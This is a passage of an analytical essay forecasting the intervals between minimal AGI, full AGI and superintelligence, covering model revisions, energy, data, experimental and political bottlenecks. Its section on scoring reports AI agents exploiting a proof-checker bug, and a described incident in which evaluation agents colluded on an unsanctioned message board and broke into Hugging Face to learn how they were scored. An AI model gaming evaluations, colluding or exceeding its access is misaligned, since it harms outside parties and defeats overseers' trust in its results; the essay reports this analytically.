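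The August version also made takeoff slower by including the time it takes to train a new model. Before, a better algorithm immediately made the company's AI more capable, but in reality the company first has to use the algorithm in a training run. For example, if superintelligence is six generations of models away and each takes two months to train, takeoff takes at least a year unless the company shortens the training runs. So this change mainly removes the fastest takeoffs.

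Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, corrected for missing factors more crudely. He gave each simulated takeoff a maximum length of two, five or ten years, or no maximum, all equally likely, to represent AI's help with making chips. He also gave a quarter of the runs a minimum of six months, to represent unknown steps that have to happen one after another. These are reasonable ways to express uncertainty, but they show how much the shortest and longest takeoffs in a forecast can depend on the forecaster's own opinion.

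### The revision of November 2026

METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before led to a much larger revision. In November, Lifland and colleagues all forecast that SAR would probably arrive in 2027, and their estimates of the chance that TED-AI would arrive before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%. Three months earlier, Lifland's median for AC, an easier milestone than SAR, had been January 2030. In those three months his dates moved earlier by more than two years, which is as long as his whole median takeoff.

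These forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. In *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI*, the LessWrong writer Oscar calculated that allowing for such a slowdown makes the forecasts' median dates for TED-AI seven to nine months later.

Lifland and colleagues used several simple extrapolations, plus a version of the full model that keeps only the simulated futures consistent with METR's estimate.

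| Method | When SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| AI's research taste keeps improving at its recent pace | July or September 2027 |
| Self-reported labour uplift keeps growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Anthropic's research tasks keep moving to higher levels of automation | Late 2027 |
| The extra uplift from each ECI point keeps rising | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's toy model, if software alone can sustain an explosion | Some time in 2027 |
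| Full model, keeping runs with a 1.7x speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The first row has two dates because the calculation was done with and without uncertainty about its inputs. In the fourth row, the earlier date is based on the assumption that AI gave no meaningful help a year ago and all the speed-up has happened since, and the later one is based on staff reports. The first three methods leave out any further acceleration from AI, which would make SAR arrive sooner. Most of the rows use METR's report or other information from Anthropic, so they could all be wrong for the same reason.

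The filtered model gives the earliest date because, in the runs it keeps, AI's taste typically matches a median researcher's by September 2026, and AI then speeds up its own development. Also requiring a speed-up of only 1.2x in May moved the dates later. A company that goes from 1.2x to 1.7x in six months is accelerating quickly, but less quickly than the companies in most of the runs that reach 1.7x by November.

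Very few runs passed the filter, fewer than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version from August. His assumptions help to explain why. A coding uplift of 2x in August that grew as he expected would reach about 2.5x in November, but making overall progress 1.7 times as fast requires an uplift of about 3x to 6x across all research labour. Lifland and colleagues examined several possible errors in the model, including how it treats coding just before AC, but reached no firm conclusion.

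Filtering also treats METR's estimate as certain. Suppose there was a 4% chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7x, and METR's evidence was ten times as likely if the speed-up was real. The chance would then rise to about 29%. A higher figure is defensible if the old model was wrong and its 4% deserves little weight, but then it's odd to use the few runs of that model that pass the filter to date everything that follows.

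The November forecasts leave little time between SAR and TED-AI. TED-AI can hardly come before SAR, since it has to be good at AI research, among other things. A forecaster who gives a 50% chance of TED-AI before 2028 and, say, a 75% chance of SAR by then must therefore think that if SAR arrives in 2027, there is a two-thirds chance of TED-AI by the end of that year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50% but agrees that TED-AI or superintelligence would follow quickly.

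| Forecast | From | To | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* scenario | SC, March 2027 | ASI, December 2027 | 9 months |
| *Takeoff Forecast*, April 2025 | SC, March 2027 (assumed) | ASI, April 2028 | 13 months |
| Kokotajlo, early 2026 | AC, late 2029 | ASI | About 1 year (median length) |
| Lifland, early 2026 | AC, early 2032 | ASI | About 2 years (median length) |
| Lifland, early 2026 | AC, early 2032 | TED-AI, January 2035 | About 3 years (between median dates) |
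| All authors, November 2026 | SAR, probably in 2027 | TED-AI, 35–65% before 2028 | Often less than a year |

None of these is Legg's gap between minimal and full AGI, because the models have no milestone for minimal AGI. If TED-AI is roughly equivalent to full AGI, the step from full AGI to superintelligence is only part of the time from AC to ASI, so the authors' typical figure for that step must be under one or two years.

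### AI 2027 compared with events

*AI 2027* made numerical predictions, so its errors can be measured. Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that by the end of 2025, progress on the predicted quantities was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. They later raised this estimate to 75%, and in August the AI Futures Project gave a range of 70–90%.

The accuracy of individual predictions varied a lot. *AI 2027* predicted that models would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, while its valuation took four months longer than predicted to reach $500 billion. METR's time horizons grew 1.04 times as fast as *AI 2027*'s model implied at the scenario's pace, but only 0.66 times as fast as the originally published curve, which contained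 an error.

Most of the scenario's qualitative predictions for 2025 were accurate, but those for mid-2026 were less so. In the scenario, China merges its AI projects into one national effort, which had not happened. The AI Futures Project also doubts that OpenAI and Anthropic have reached the predicted level of security.

Outside assessments are similar. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises an analysis by *MIT Technology Review*, which found the scenario largely right about revenue, data centres, coding and hacking but weak on how society would respond. Until a few weeks before the article, the consultant Johannes Haus, who tracks 66 testable hypotheses from the scenario, estimated real progress at about 70% of the scenario's.

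The prediction of how much AI would speed up software research, which is the most relevant to takeoff, was at first the least accurate. The blog Second Thoughts pointed out that the speedup was only 17% of what was predicted, by the authors' own estimate, and that the 65% mostly reflected benchmark scores and data centres. One of the authors replied that AI companies' revenue had since passed the prediction. Revenue is good evidence that customers find AI useful, but only weak evidence about whether AI speeds up research.

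After METR's report, Lifland and colleagues put the same quantity five months ahead of the scenario, whereas the earlier estimate had put it behind. Some of this change is real progress, since the models of late 2026 are far better than those of 2025. But the team had also lowered its estimate of how much AI helped in early 2025, and the new figure comes from a different method at a different company. The size of the change is a reason to treat the five-month lead with caution.

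Slow progress before takeoff doesn't imply a slow takeoff. Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that at 65% of the scenario's pace, a takeoff that fills 2027 in the scenario would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in chips and staff moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The calculation stretches the takeoff by about the same factor as the years before it. But the speed of takeoff depends on how strongly AI improves AI research, and progress in 2025, when AI contributed little, provides almost no evidence about that.

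### Objections to the models

The best-known criticism concerns the 2025 timelines model rather than the takeoff forecast. In mid-2025 a critic writing as titotal objected to its accelerating curve, on which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite within 45 months, whatever its starting length. An AI that starts at one minute reaches a working year (2,000 hours) only about seven months after one that starts at an hour. On an ordinary exponential curve, the gap would be more than two years. So the date depends much more on the assumed shape of the curve than on AI's measured ability. Titotal argued that past data gave little support for this shape.

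The authors replied that the criticism didn't overturn their main conclusion, that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility, and challenged critics to produce a better forecast. Lifland later accepted that the resulting corrections might shift the median forecast significantly. Between April and July 2025 his median for TED-AI moved from 2031 to 2033, partly because of corrections to the model. The AI Futures Model still uses an accelerating curve by default, because AI that outperforms people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. This is a good reason to expect the curve to bend upwards eventually, but not necessarily soon.

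*I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) raises a different objection to the November revision. Tadepalli argues that METR's evidence is about automating AI research, while people who expect superintelligence to take a long time mostly doubt the next step, from SAR to TED-AI. That step, which may need data from outside AI research, seems to be the weakest part of the models. AI Futures describes its conversion from research ability to general ability as "very rough". If that conversion is wrong, SAR could arrive in 2027 and full AGI several years later.

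Tadepalli also doubts that AI labour explains most of Anthropic's acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power for training, but not for experiments. If computing power for experiments had grown at twice its usual rate, overall progress would be 1.24 times as fast with no additional help from AI, according to a model by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. Tadepalli thinks this probably happened, because a company has good reason to give its researchers more chips when they become more productive. If so, the feedback loop would look stronger than it is, because no company can keep speeding up its chip purchases indefinitely.

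His other argument concerns what a very high uplift would mean. He had previously explained METR's result with a sevenfold increase in researchers' speed. He now points out that in Greenblatt's model, a company with that uplift would rather lose 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its experimental computing power, than its best AI. The 98% makes sense if making everyone seven times as fast is worth as much as having 49 (7²) times as many people. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their colleagues or 30% of their team's computing power. Tadepalli calculates that this implies an uplift of only about 1.3x.

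But the OpenAI researchers compared the latest AI with GPT-5.2 rather than with no AI, so the 1.3x excludes any speedup from GPT-5.2 itself. They also work at a different company from the one METR studied. The survey is still a good reason to doubt that researchers are seven times as fast, and a smaller uplift would make SAR in 2027 less likely.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the forecasts with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, the time horizons in *AI 2027* are 111 times as long as the tasks AI completes at OpenAI and 114 times as long as those at Google. For estimates that convert ECI scores into METR's time horizons, the ratios are 33 and 41. If horizons double every 3.5 to five months, a 33-fold difference equals a year and a half to just over two years of progress. Naam also finds that the gap widened between June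 and October, so real work was not just following the same curve with a delay.

Naam's ratios may not measure ability alone, since staff don't choose their tasks to make a fair test and a request can fail because it was vague. But a company's staff deal with vague requests all the time, so the ratios still show why agreement between time-horizon models isn't enough to predict when AI will be able to replace those staff.

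### Data and judgement in the models

The simulations make it easy to see what follows from a set of assumptions, but their precision can hide how little evidence supports some of those assumptions.

| Input | Main basis |
|---|---|
| Growth in time horizons | METR's measurements, mostly on software tasks |
| Growth in chips and staff | Past trends, with a judgement about when they will slow |
| Current coding uplift | One developer study and staff surveys, combined by judgement |
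| Ability an AC needs | Judgement |
| The best researcher's advantage over the median one | Small surveys and judgement |
| How quickly AI's research taste improves | AI's progress in other fields, early test results and judgement |
| General ability of an AI with a given research ability | Judgement |
| AI's help with making chips | Outside the model, so each forecaster adjusts for it |

The inputs with the best data mostly determine when AC arrives. Those that determine the length of takeoff are further down the table and have weaker data. In August, Lifland raised his estimate of how quickly taste improves from 2.1 to 2.3 after seeing P-Zero Research's early results, while Halstead used 2.69 and Kokotajlo used 3, though all three saw much the same evidence. All three estimated that the best researcher makes about four times as much progress per experiment as a median one. No one has directly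 measured either this advantage or how quickly taste improves.

In December 2025 Kokotajlo expected little evidence about takeoff speed within a year, and thought disputes over how to build the model mattered more than better values for its inputs. METR's report arrived sooner than he expected, but it covers only the first part of the sequence, in which people direct the research and AI helps. The part after SAR will remain untested until a company has an AI that can replace its researchers. If the faster runs are right, there may be only months left by then to correct the model.

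## What could lengthen the intervals

In the simulation models, the main limits on AI research are chips, labour and research taste. A shortage of training data, slow laboratory experiments or a political decision to stop could also delay progress after minimal AGI, but the models leave out such obstacles or treat them only roughly. Genewein and colleagues list seven possible bottlenecks between AGI and superintelligence, but find it hard to say which would halt progress for years and which would only slow it.

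An obstacle lengthens a gap only if it delays the second milestone more than the first. If a shortage of electricity delays minimal AGI and full AGI by a year each, the gap between them stays the same. But if Legg's dates are right, a shortage that begins in 2030 could come after minimal AGI and delay only full AGI.

### Training data

Language models learn from text, and the amount used to train them is growing faster than the amount people write. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that developers could run out of suitable text within this decade. Images, audio and video would last longer, but people probably can't produce enough of those either. If full AGI needs much larger models trained in the current way, the shortage would lengthen the interval between minimal and full AGI.

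AI can write new text, but a model that trains on its own unfiltered output stops improving and can get worse. Developers get better results by keeping only the good output. If a model solves a certain kind of problem in 10% of its attempts, it has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. The next model can learn from the correct solution if a computer can recognise it. Without a reliable check, nine tenths of the new training data would be wrong.

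Simulations are another source of data. DeepMind trained its Adaptive Agent on a very large set of automatically generated tasks and repeatedly selected the most useful ones. With this method, developers can generate more data by using more chips.

The shortage should therefore be worst for abilities that are hard to simulate well and slow to check, such as running a hospital. These are probably also among the last abilities AI needs for full AGI. A better learning method could help, since people become experts after reading a tiny fraction of the text a language model is trained on.

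Little evidence so far suggests that a lack of data is slowing AI down. OpenAI's pretraining loss fell faster in 2026 than before, which would be surprising if the company had run out of useful text. But pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text and code, so it is weak evidence about the supply of data on tasks that take a person years.

### Chips, memory and electricity

A developer that can't get enough chips or power has to train smaller models and run fewer copies of them. In November 2026 the International Energy Agency (IEA) projected that the world's data centres would use about 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, double the current level (Kitson, 2026, *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*). The projection comes from the IEA's Stated Policies Scenario, which is based on policies governments have already set out (Euronews, 2026, *Data centre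 energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns*).

If data centre electricity use doubled by 2030, it would roughly continue its recent pace. IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* (2026) reports 17% growth in 2025, and five years at that rate would multiply consumption by 2.2. AI-focused data centres are growing faster than the rest. IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects that their consumption will triple over the period, which is about 25% a year if the period is five years.

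Even 25% more electricity a year is slow growth compared with the recent growth of AI computing power, which Genewein and colleagues' figures for spending and computing power per dollar imply is 3.75-fold a year. If computing power per watt improved 1.5-fold a year, the rate they use for computing power per dollar, 25% more electricity each year would allow total computing power to grow about 1.9-fold a year. The table shows how long a thousandfold increase in effective compute would take.

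| Growth in computing power | If algorithms improve 3-fold a year | If algorithms improve 6-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3.75-fold a year (recent trend) | 2.9 years | 2.2 years |
| 1.9-fold a year (electricity is the limit) | 4.0 years | 2.9 years |
| None | 6.3 years | 3.9 years |

A shortage of electricity would therefore add about a year, or eight months if algorithms improve at the faster rate. It would add even less if AI sped up algorithm research, unless that research needs many more chips for experiments.

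The largest training runs could keep growing faster than total computing power for a while, because a company can devote a larger share of its chips to one model. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimated in 2025 that these runs could grow another 10,000-fold before they met limits on power and other inputs. At the trend of 4.5-fold a year, that would take about six years, until around 2031. On Legg's dates, full AGI would arrive around then at the earliest. The limits would therefore lengthen the gap from full AGI to superintelligence and, in his slower scenarios, the gap from minimal to full AGI.

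Equipment is a more immediate constraint than money. The IEA puts the capital spending of five technology companies at more than $400 billion in 2025, with a further rise of 75% expected in 2026. Its *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) reports that their spending had overtaken world investment in oil and gas production. Yet the agency barely changed its outlook for 2030, because equipment is scarce. Its list of bottlenecks includes gas turbines, transformers, grid connections, transmission lines, memory chips and advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory into one unit. Android Authority reported in December 2026 that the market researcher IDC estimates supply agreements and locked-in AI orders take about half of available memory capacity.

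*AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) describes power grids as a tighter bottleneck than AI chips. The IEA counted 93 large "AI factories" with a projected capacity of around 50 gigawatts. Running at full power all year, they would use about 440 terawatt-hours, most of the increase in electricity use that the IEA expects from all data centres. But developers won't build everything they have planned. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (November 2026) reports that projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the local grids can now support.

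Some of the delay comes from rules and could end sooner than delay caused by equipment shortages. IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* estimates that more than 2,500 gigawatts of projects are waiting for a grid connection, including wind farms, solar farms, batteries and data centres. Better grid technology and more flexible connection rules could allow up to 1,600 gigawatts of these projects to connect in the near term.

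Developers can also generate their own power. Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* gives the IEA's estimate that gas plants at data centres could supply 15 to 27 gigawatts by 2030, between a third and a half of what the 93 AI factories would need. But orders for turbines to power data centres rose by 70% in 2025, so developers who avoid the wait for a grid connection may still have to wait for turbines.

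The field-sized version of superintelligence depends on how much power each copy of an AI needs. Suppose it takes the 200,000 copies in the earlier example. If each copy ran on a server drawing 10 kilowatts, together they would need two gigawatts, or 4% of the planned AI factories' capacity. If each needed a megawatt, they would need 200 gigawatts, four times the capacity of all 93 factories. So an AI that can match top experts only by using enormous amounts of power could exist for years before anyone could run a research field's worth of copies.

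The benefit of adding chips may also grow more slowly than the number of chips. Genewein and colleagues point out that as models grow, chips can spend more time waiting for data from memory or from other chips than calculating. New kinds of hardware might fix this, but someone would have to design and manufacture them first.

### Experiments and factories

An AI that thinks a thousand times as fast as a person still has to wait for a chemical reaction. If waiting takes up a share w of a project's time, and AI makes the rest of the work s times as fast, then

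speed-up of the project = 1 / (w + (1 − w)/s)

| Share of time spent waiting | Thinking 10 times as fast | Thinking 1,000 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.2 | 91 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| 80% | 1.2 | 1.2 |

AI should speed up some fields much more than others. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, mathematics, computer science and computational biology should speed up most, because researchers can rely on reasoning or simulation. Particle physics and drug development should speed up less, because their experiments are slow or expensive.

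Physical delays matter most for the definition of superintelligence in *From AGI to ASI*. An AI that does ten years of a field's research in one year can spend at most that year waiting for experiments. In much of biology, that could be impossible however intelligent the AI is, unless it finds faster experiments or needs fewer of them. An AI could still be far better than any individual biologist, because biologists have to wait for the same experiments. Physical delays could therefore put years between the two versions of superintelligence.

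A better researcher can reduce the waiting by ruling out more hypotheses before starting an experiment, and a better-funded one can run hundreds of experiments at once. Simulations can replace some experiments, though Genewein and colleagues doubt that they will be precise enough for new organisms or for weather over long periods. Running experiments in parallel doesn't help when each one depends on the result of the last.

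Factories and power lines take longer to build than most experiments take to run. The IEA's timeline of data-centre bottlenecks extends to about six years. If minimal AGI arrived at the end of 2027, people would already have ordered most of the large equipment available over the following two years. An AI could use that equipment better but could add little to it. Over six years, an AI could help design new chips, plan factories and get them running.

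A software intelligence explosion by definition needs no extra chips, so it could happen even if construction is slow. But slow construction matters more if the explosion runs out of easy improvements halfway, because the next large increase in hardware might be years away. A takeoff that didn't finish in months could then last much longer.

### The abstraction barrier

Physical experiments would be even more important if AI can't form new concepts without them. Alexander Lerchner, a co-author of *From AGI to ASI*, proposes that AI trained on human language inherits concepts such as force and causality without being able to discover them. People developed those concepts over thousands of years by observing the world and testing ideas about it. An AI that can only recombine them might be faster and remember more than any person, yet never form a fundamentally new concept. Genewein and colleagues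 call this possible limit the abstraction barrier.

They illustrate this with a thought experiment in which a modern model is trained on as much text as today's models, but with only the scientific knowledge people had before Newton. It seems very unlikely that the model could reason its way to general relativity without calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism.

But people with the same knowledge couldn't have done that by thinking alone either. They needed more than two centuries, with telescopes, laboratories and many intermediate theories. A fair comparison would also give the AI instruments and let it build on its own results. Hassabis's Einstein Test, which starts from the physics of 1911, is fairer because a person did make the step from there.

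Lerchner also makes the philosophical claim that computation can't discover basic concepts without an agent that has experiences. This is much harder to test than the practical claim that an AI has to interact with the world. If the practical claim is true but experience makes no difference, a robot laboratory might be enough to overcome the barrier.

If the barrier is real, it would mainly lengthen the step from minimal to full AGI, because only full AGI must be able to invent fundamental concepts. It might delay a collective superintelligence less, since a huge number of AIs stuck near human level could still outproduce a whole research field. That could happen before any AI met Legg's definition of full AGI.

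The mathematical results of 2026 weaken the case for a barrier but don't rule one out, because a new proof doesn't have to contain a new concept. Stronger evidence against a barrier would be an AI introducing a definition or theory that mathematicians then found useful for other problems. Even that ability might not carry over to physics, because an AI can explore mathematics, unlike physics, entirely inside a computer.

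### Scoring work that is better than any human's

AI developers improve a model by rewarding good work, which requires someone or something to recognise it. Research proposals are harder for people to judge than school essays. If an AI's proposals were much better than any human's, people might not be able to tell which of two proposals was better.

Graders who are only slightly better than chance can still be useful, but a developer needs many of them. The table shows how many independent judgements it takes for a majority vote to be right 95% of the time.

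| How often one judgement is right | Judgements needed |
|---|---|
| 77% | About 7 |
| 60% | About 65 |
| 52% | About 1,700 |

The first row is the rate at which human experts agreed with the final verdicts in the *TASTE* comparison of research proposals. If AI's work improved until experts were right only 52% of the time, each reliable verdict would take more than 200 times as many votes. If all the graders make the same mistake, perhaps because they prefer confident writing, extra votes only make the wrong answer look more certain.

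Automatic scoring is cheaper, but an AI can learn to get a high score without doing the work. Genewein and colleagues describe a simulated mathematics conference in which groups of AI agents tried to prove increasingly difficult conjectures. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and other agents copied the trick. Some objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they had no way to stop the cheating.

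Something similar happened outside a simulation in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's investigation found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored. A developer who rewards that kind of success gets an AI that is better at beating evaluations, and may mistake it for one that is better at research.

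This problem gets harder as AI improves, so it should lengthen the gap after full AGI more than the gap before it. Recursive self-improvement would be especially vulnerable, because an AI that designs a new successor every week needs a reliable way to tell each time whether the new version is better.

Genewein and colleagues suggest two kinds of solution. Developers could automate the creation of tests, for example by having AIs compete against each other or set each other problems. They could also reward progress on open-ended goals such as scientific discovery, measured by real-world results. But the value of a discovery may not be clear for years, so this feedback would be rare and slow. AI can also help people grade its work. Finding an error in a long argument is often easier than writing the argument, and one AI can point out the flaws in another's argument to the human grader.

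If scoring is a real limit, superintelligence should arrive in mathematics well before it arrives in public policy.

### Pauses and proposed limits

People could also decide to slow AI down. OpenAI did so twice in 2026, both times briefly. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, according to Axios. From 20 September to 1 October it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, after a research model had gained limited internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes two changes that followed: frontier training now has no live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

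The September pause lasted 11 days. The ECI usually rises 14 points a year, or about 0.4 points in 11 days, which is too little to detect. Both pauses came before minimal AGI as Legg defines it, so they may have delayed it slightly but didn't lengthen either interval.

OpenAI's new review process could have a larger effect in the long run. A model now has to pass one review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before release. Suppose superintelligence is six generations of models away and the review before staff use takes two weeks. If each generation has to pass that review before it can help build the next, the reviews add 12 weeks. That is a small delay in a six-year takeoff but a large one in a takeoff that would otherwise take nine months.

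On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each limit. The limits would change over time. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026). Because the limits concern AI that is better than people, they would mostly lengthen the interval between full AGI and superintelligence. That interval could become very long if nobody found convincing safeguards.

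The proposal needs a measure of how far AI exceeds people. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied four days later with Anthropic's own figures and an offer to work with other companies, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also thought limiting perplexity would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

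OpenAI's models support Kaplan's objection, because a limit on perplexity would have treated GPT-4o and the much more capable o3 the same. Companies could add other measures, but every benchmark eventually becomes too easy, and no one yet knows how to score superhuman work.

*AI 2040: Plan A*, from the AI Futures Project, proposes a more deliberate course. The date in its title is 13 years after the one in *AI 2027*. The plan can slow development only if governments and companies act on it.

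US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026) explains that the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. In November Casar said that a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement, was a priority for the next Congress. The full ban aims to prevent superintelligence altogether. The narrower one would still let people improve AI at their own pace, but would remove the main reason to expect a gap of only months.

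| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Gap it could lengthen |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August pause | Over; two weeks, some reinforcement learning | Neither |
| OpenAI's September pause | Over; 11 days | Neither |
| OpenAI's reviews between stages | In force at OpenAI | Both, slightly |
| Agreed limits on superhuman ability | Proposed | Mainly full AGI to superintelligence |
| *AI 2040: Plan A* | Proposed | Depends on when it starts |
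| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Introduced, not law | Both |
| Ban on recursive self-improvement | Proposed | Both |

The only measures in the table that have taken effect are OpenAI's own. More could follow quickly after a serious accident. Genewein and colleagues cite research finding strong public support for regulating AI, even when respondents are told that regulation could delay AI's benefits. They think a large accident, or a credible near miss, could make further scaling politically impossible while it was still technically possible. The September pause is a small example, since it followed an incident inside OpenAI.

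A pause just before minimal AGI might postpone it but shorten the gap that follows. If developers stop training new models while chip factories keep working, the developers will have many more chips when they start again. Kokotajlo expects a late Automated Coder to bring a very fast takeoff for a similar reason. A pause agreement that also limited the building of data centres would avoid shortening the gap in this way.

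### Competition

Competition limits how much any one company can slow progress. Suppose the leading company is three months ahead of its nearest rival and pauses for six months. The rival catches up after three months, so the pause delays the frontier by only three months. In November 2026 Epoch AI found that the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic were roughly level, which suggests that neither company could delay the frontier much alone. If all the leading developers paused together for six months, they would delay the frontier by about six months.

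Countries face the same problem with higher stakes. Genewein and colleagues describe a theory in which, under military and economic rivalry, states that adopt powerful technologies survive and expand while those that refuse tend to lose influence, whether or not the technology makes anyone's life better. Strict rules in one country could also lead developers to move to another. Genewein and colleagues consider a binding international agreement "an elusive, perhaps unrealistic, target".

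Competitive pressure probably grows as superintelligence gets closer, because a small lead could become a decisive one. But the danger probably grows too, and a government that feared losing control of its own AI would have a reason to want limits on everyone's. Oscar's figure of seven to nine months for the delay to TED-AI combines a likely future without a slowdown and a less likely one with a slowdown that could last years.

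### Slow institutions

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on people and organisations than on AI's abilities. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. But a hospital that buys a better diagnostic AI still has to retrain its staff, change its procedures and decide who is responsible for mistakes. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan want institutions to reform, and consider society's resilience the most neglected defence against the risks of AI.

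Institutions can be slow even in an emergency. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine. The American drug regulator held a key meeting on authorising it almost a month after the company announced the results of its final trial, a delay that a cleverer vaccine designer would not have shortened. One possible reason for the delay is that the regulator must announce such meetings at least 15 days in advance.

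Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan's argument is mostly about the time between an ability existing and people using it widely. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages that forecasts often mix up: technical capability, deployment and the transformation of society. The argument applies to the last two. An AI company could have a superintelligence in its data centre while hospitals were still debating how to use the minimal AGI from three years earlier.

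Slow adoption could delay improvements in AI's abilities, because revenue from customers pays for the chips. If AI brought in so little money that spending on hardware stopped growing, effective compute would grow more slowly. Organisations also supply records of how skilled people do long and complicated jobs, which developers can't easily simulate. If hospitals and law firms keep AI out, it may take longer to learn their work.

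Research inside an AI company depends much less on outside institutions. The company can give a new model to its own researchers within days, without waiting for a regulator or retraining a profession. If automated AI research is enough to reach superintelligence, slow institutions elsewhere would do little to delay it.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan take automated AI research seriously but don't assume that it leads to superintelligence. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. Unlike the rest of their argument, this claim is about what AI can do, so if the gap keeps growing, the step from minimal to full AGI would take longer even if every institution adopted AI overnight.
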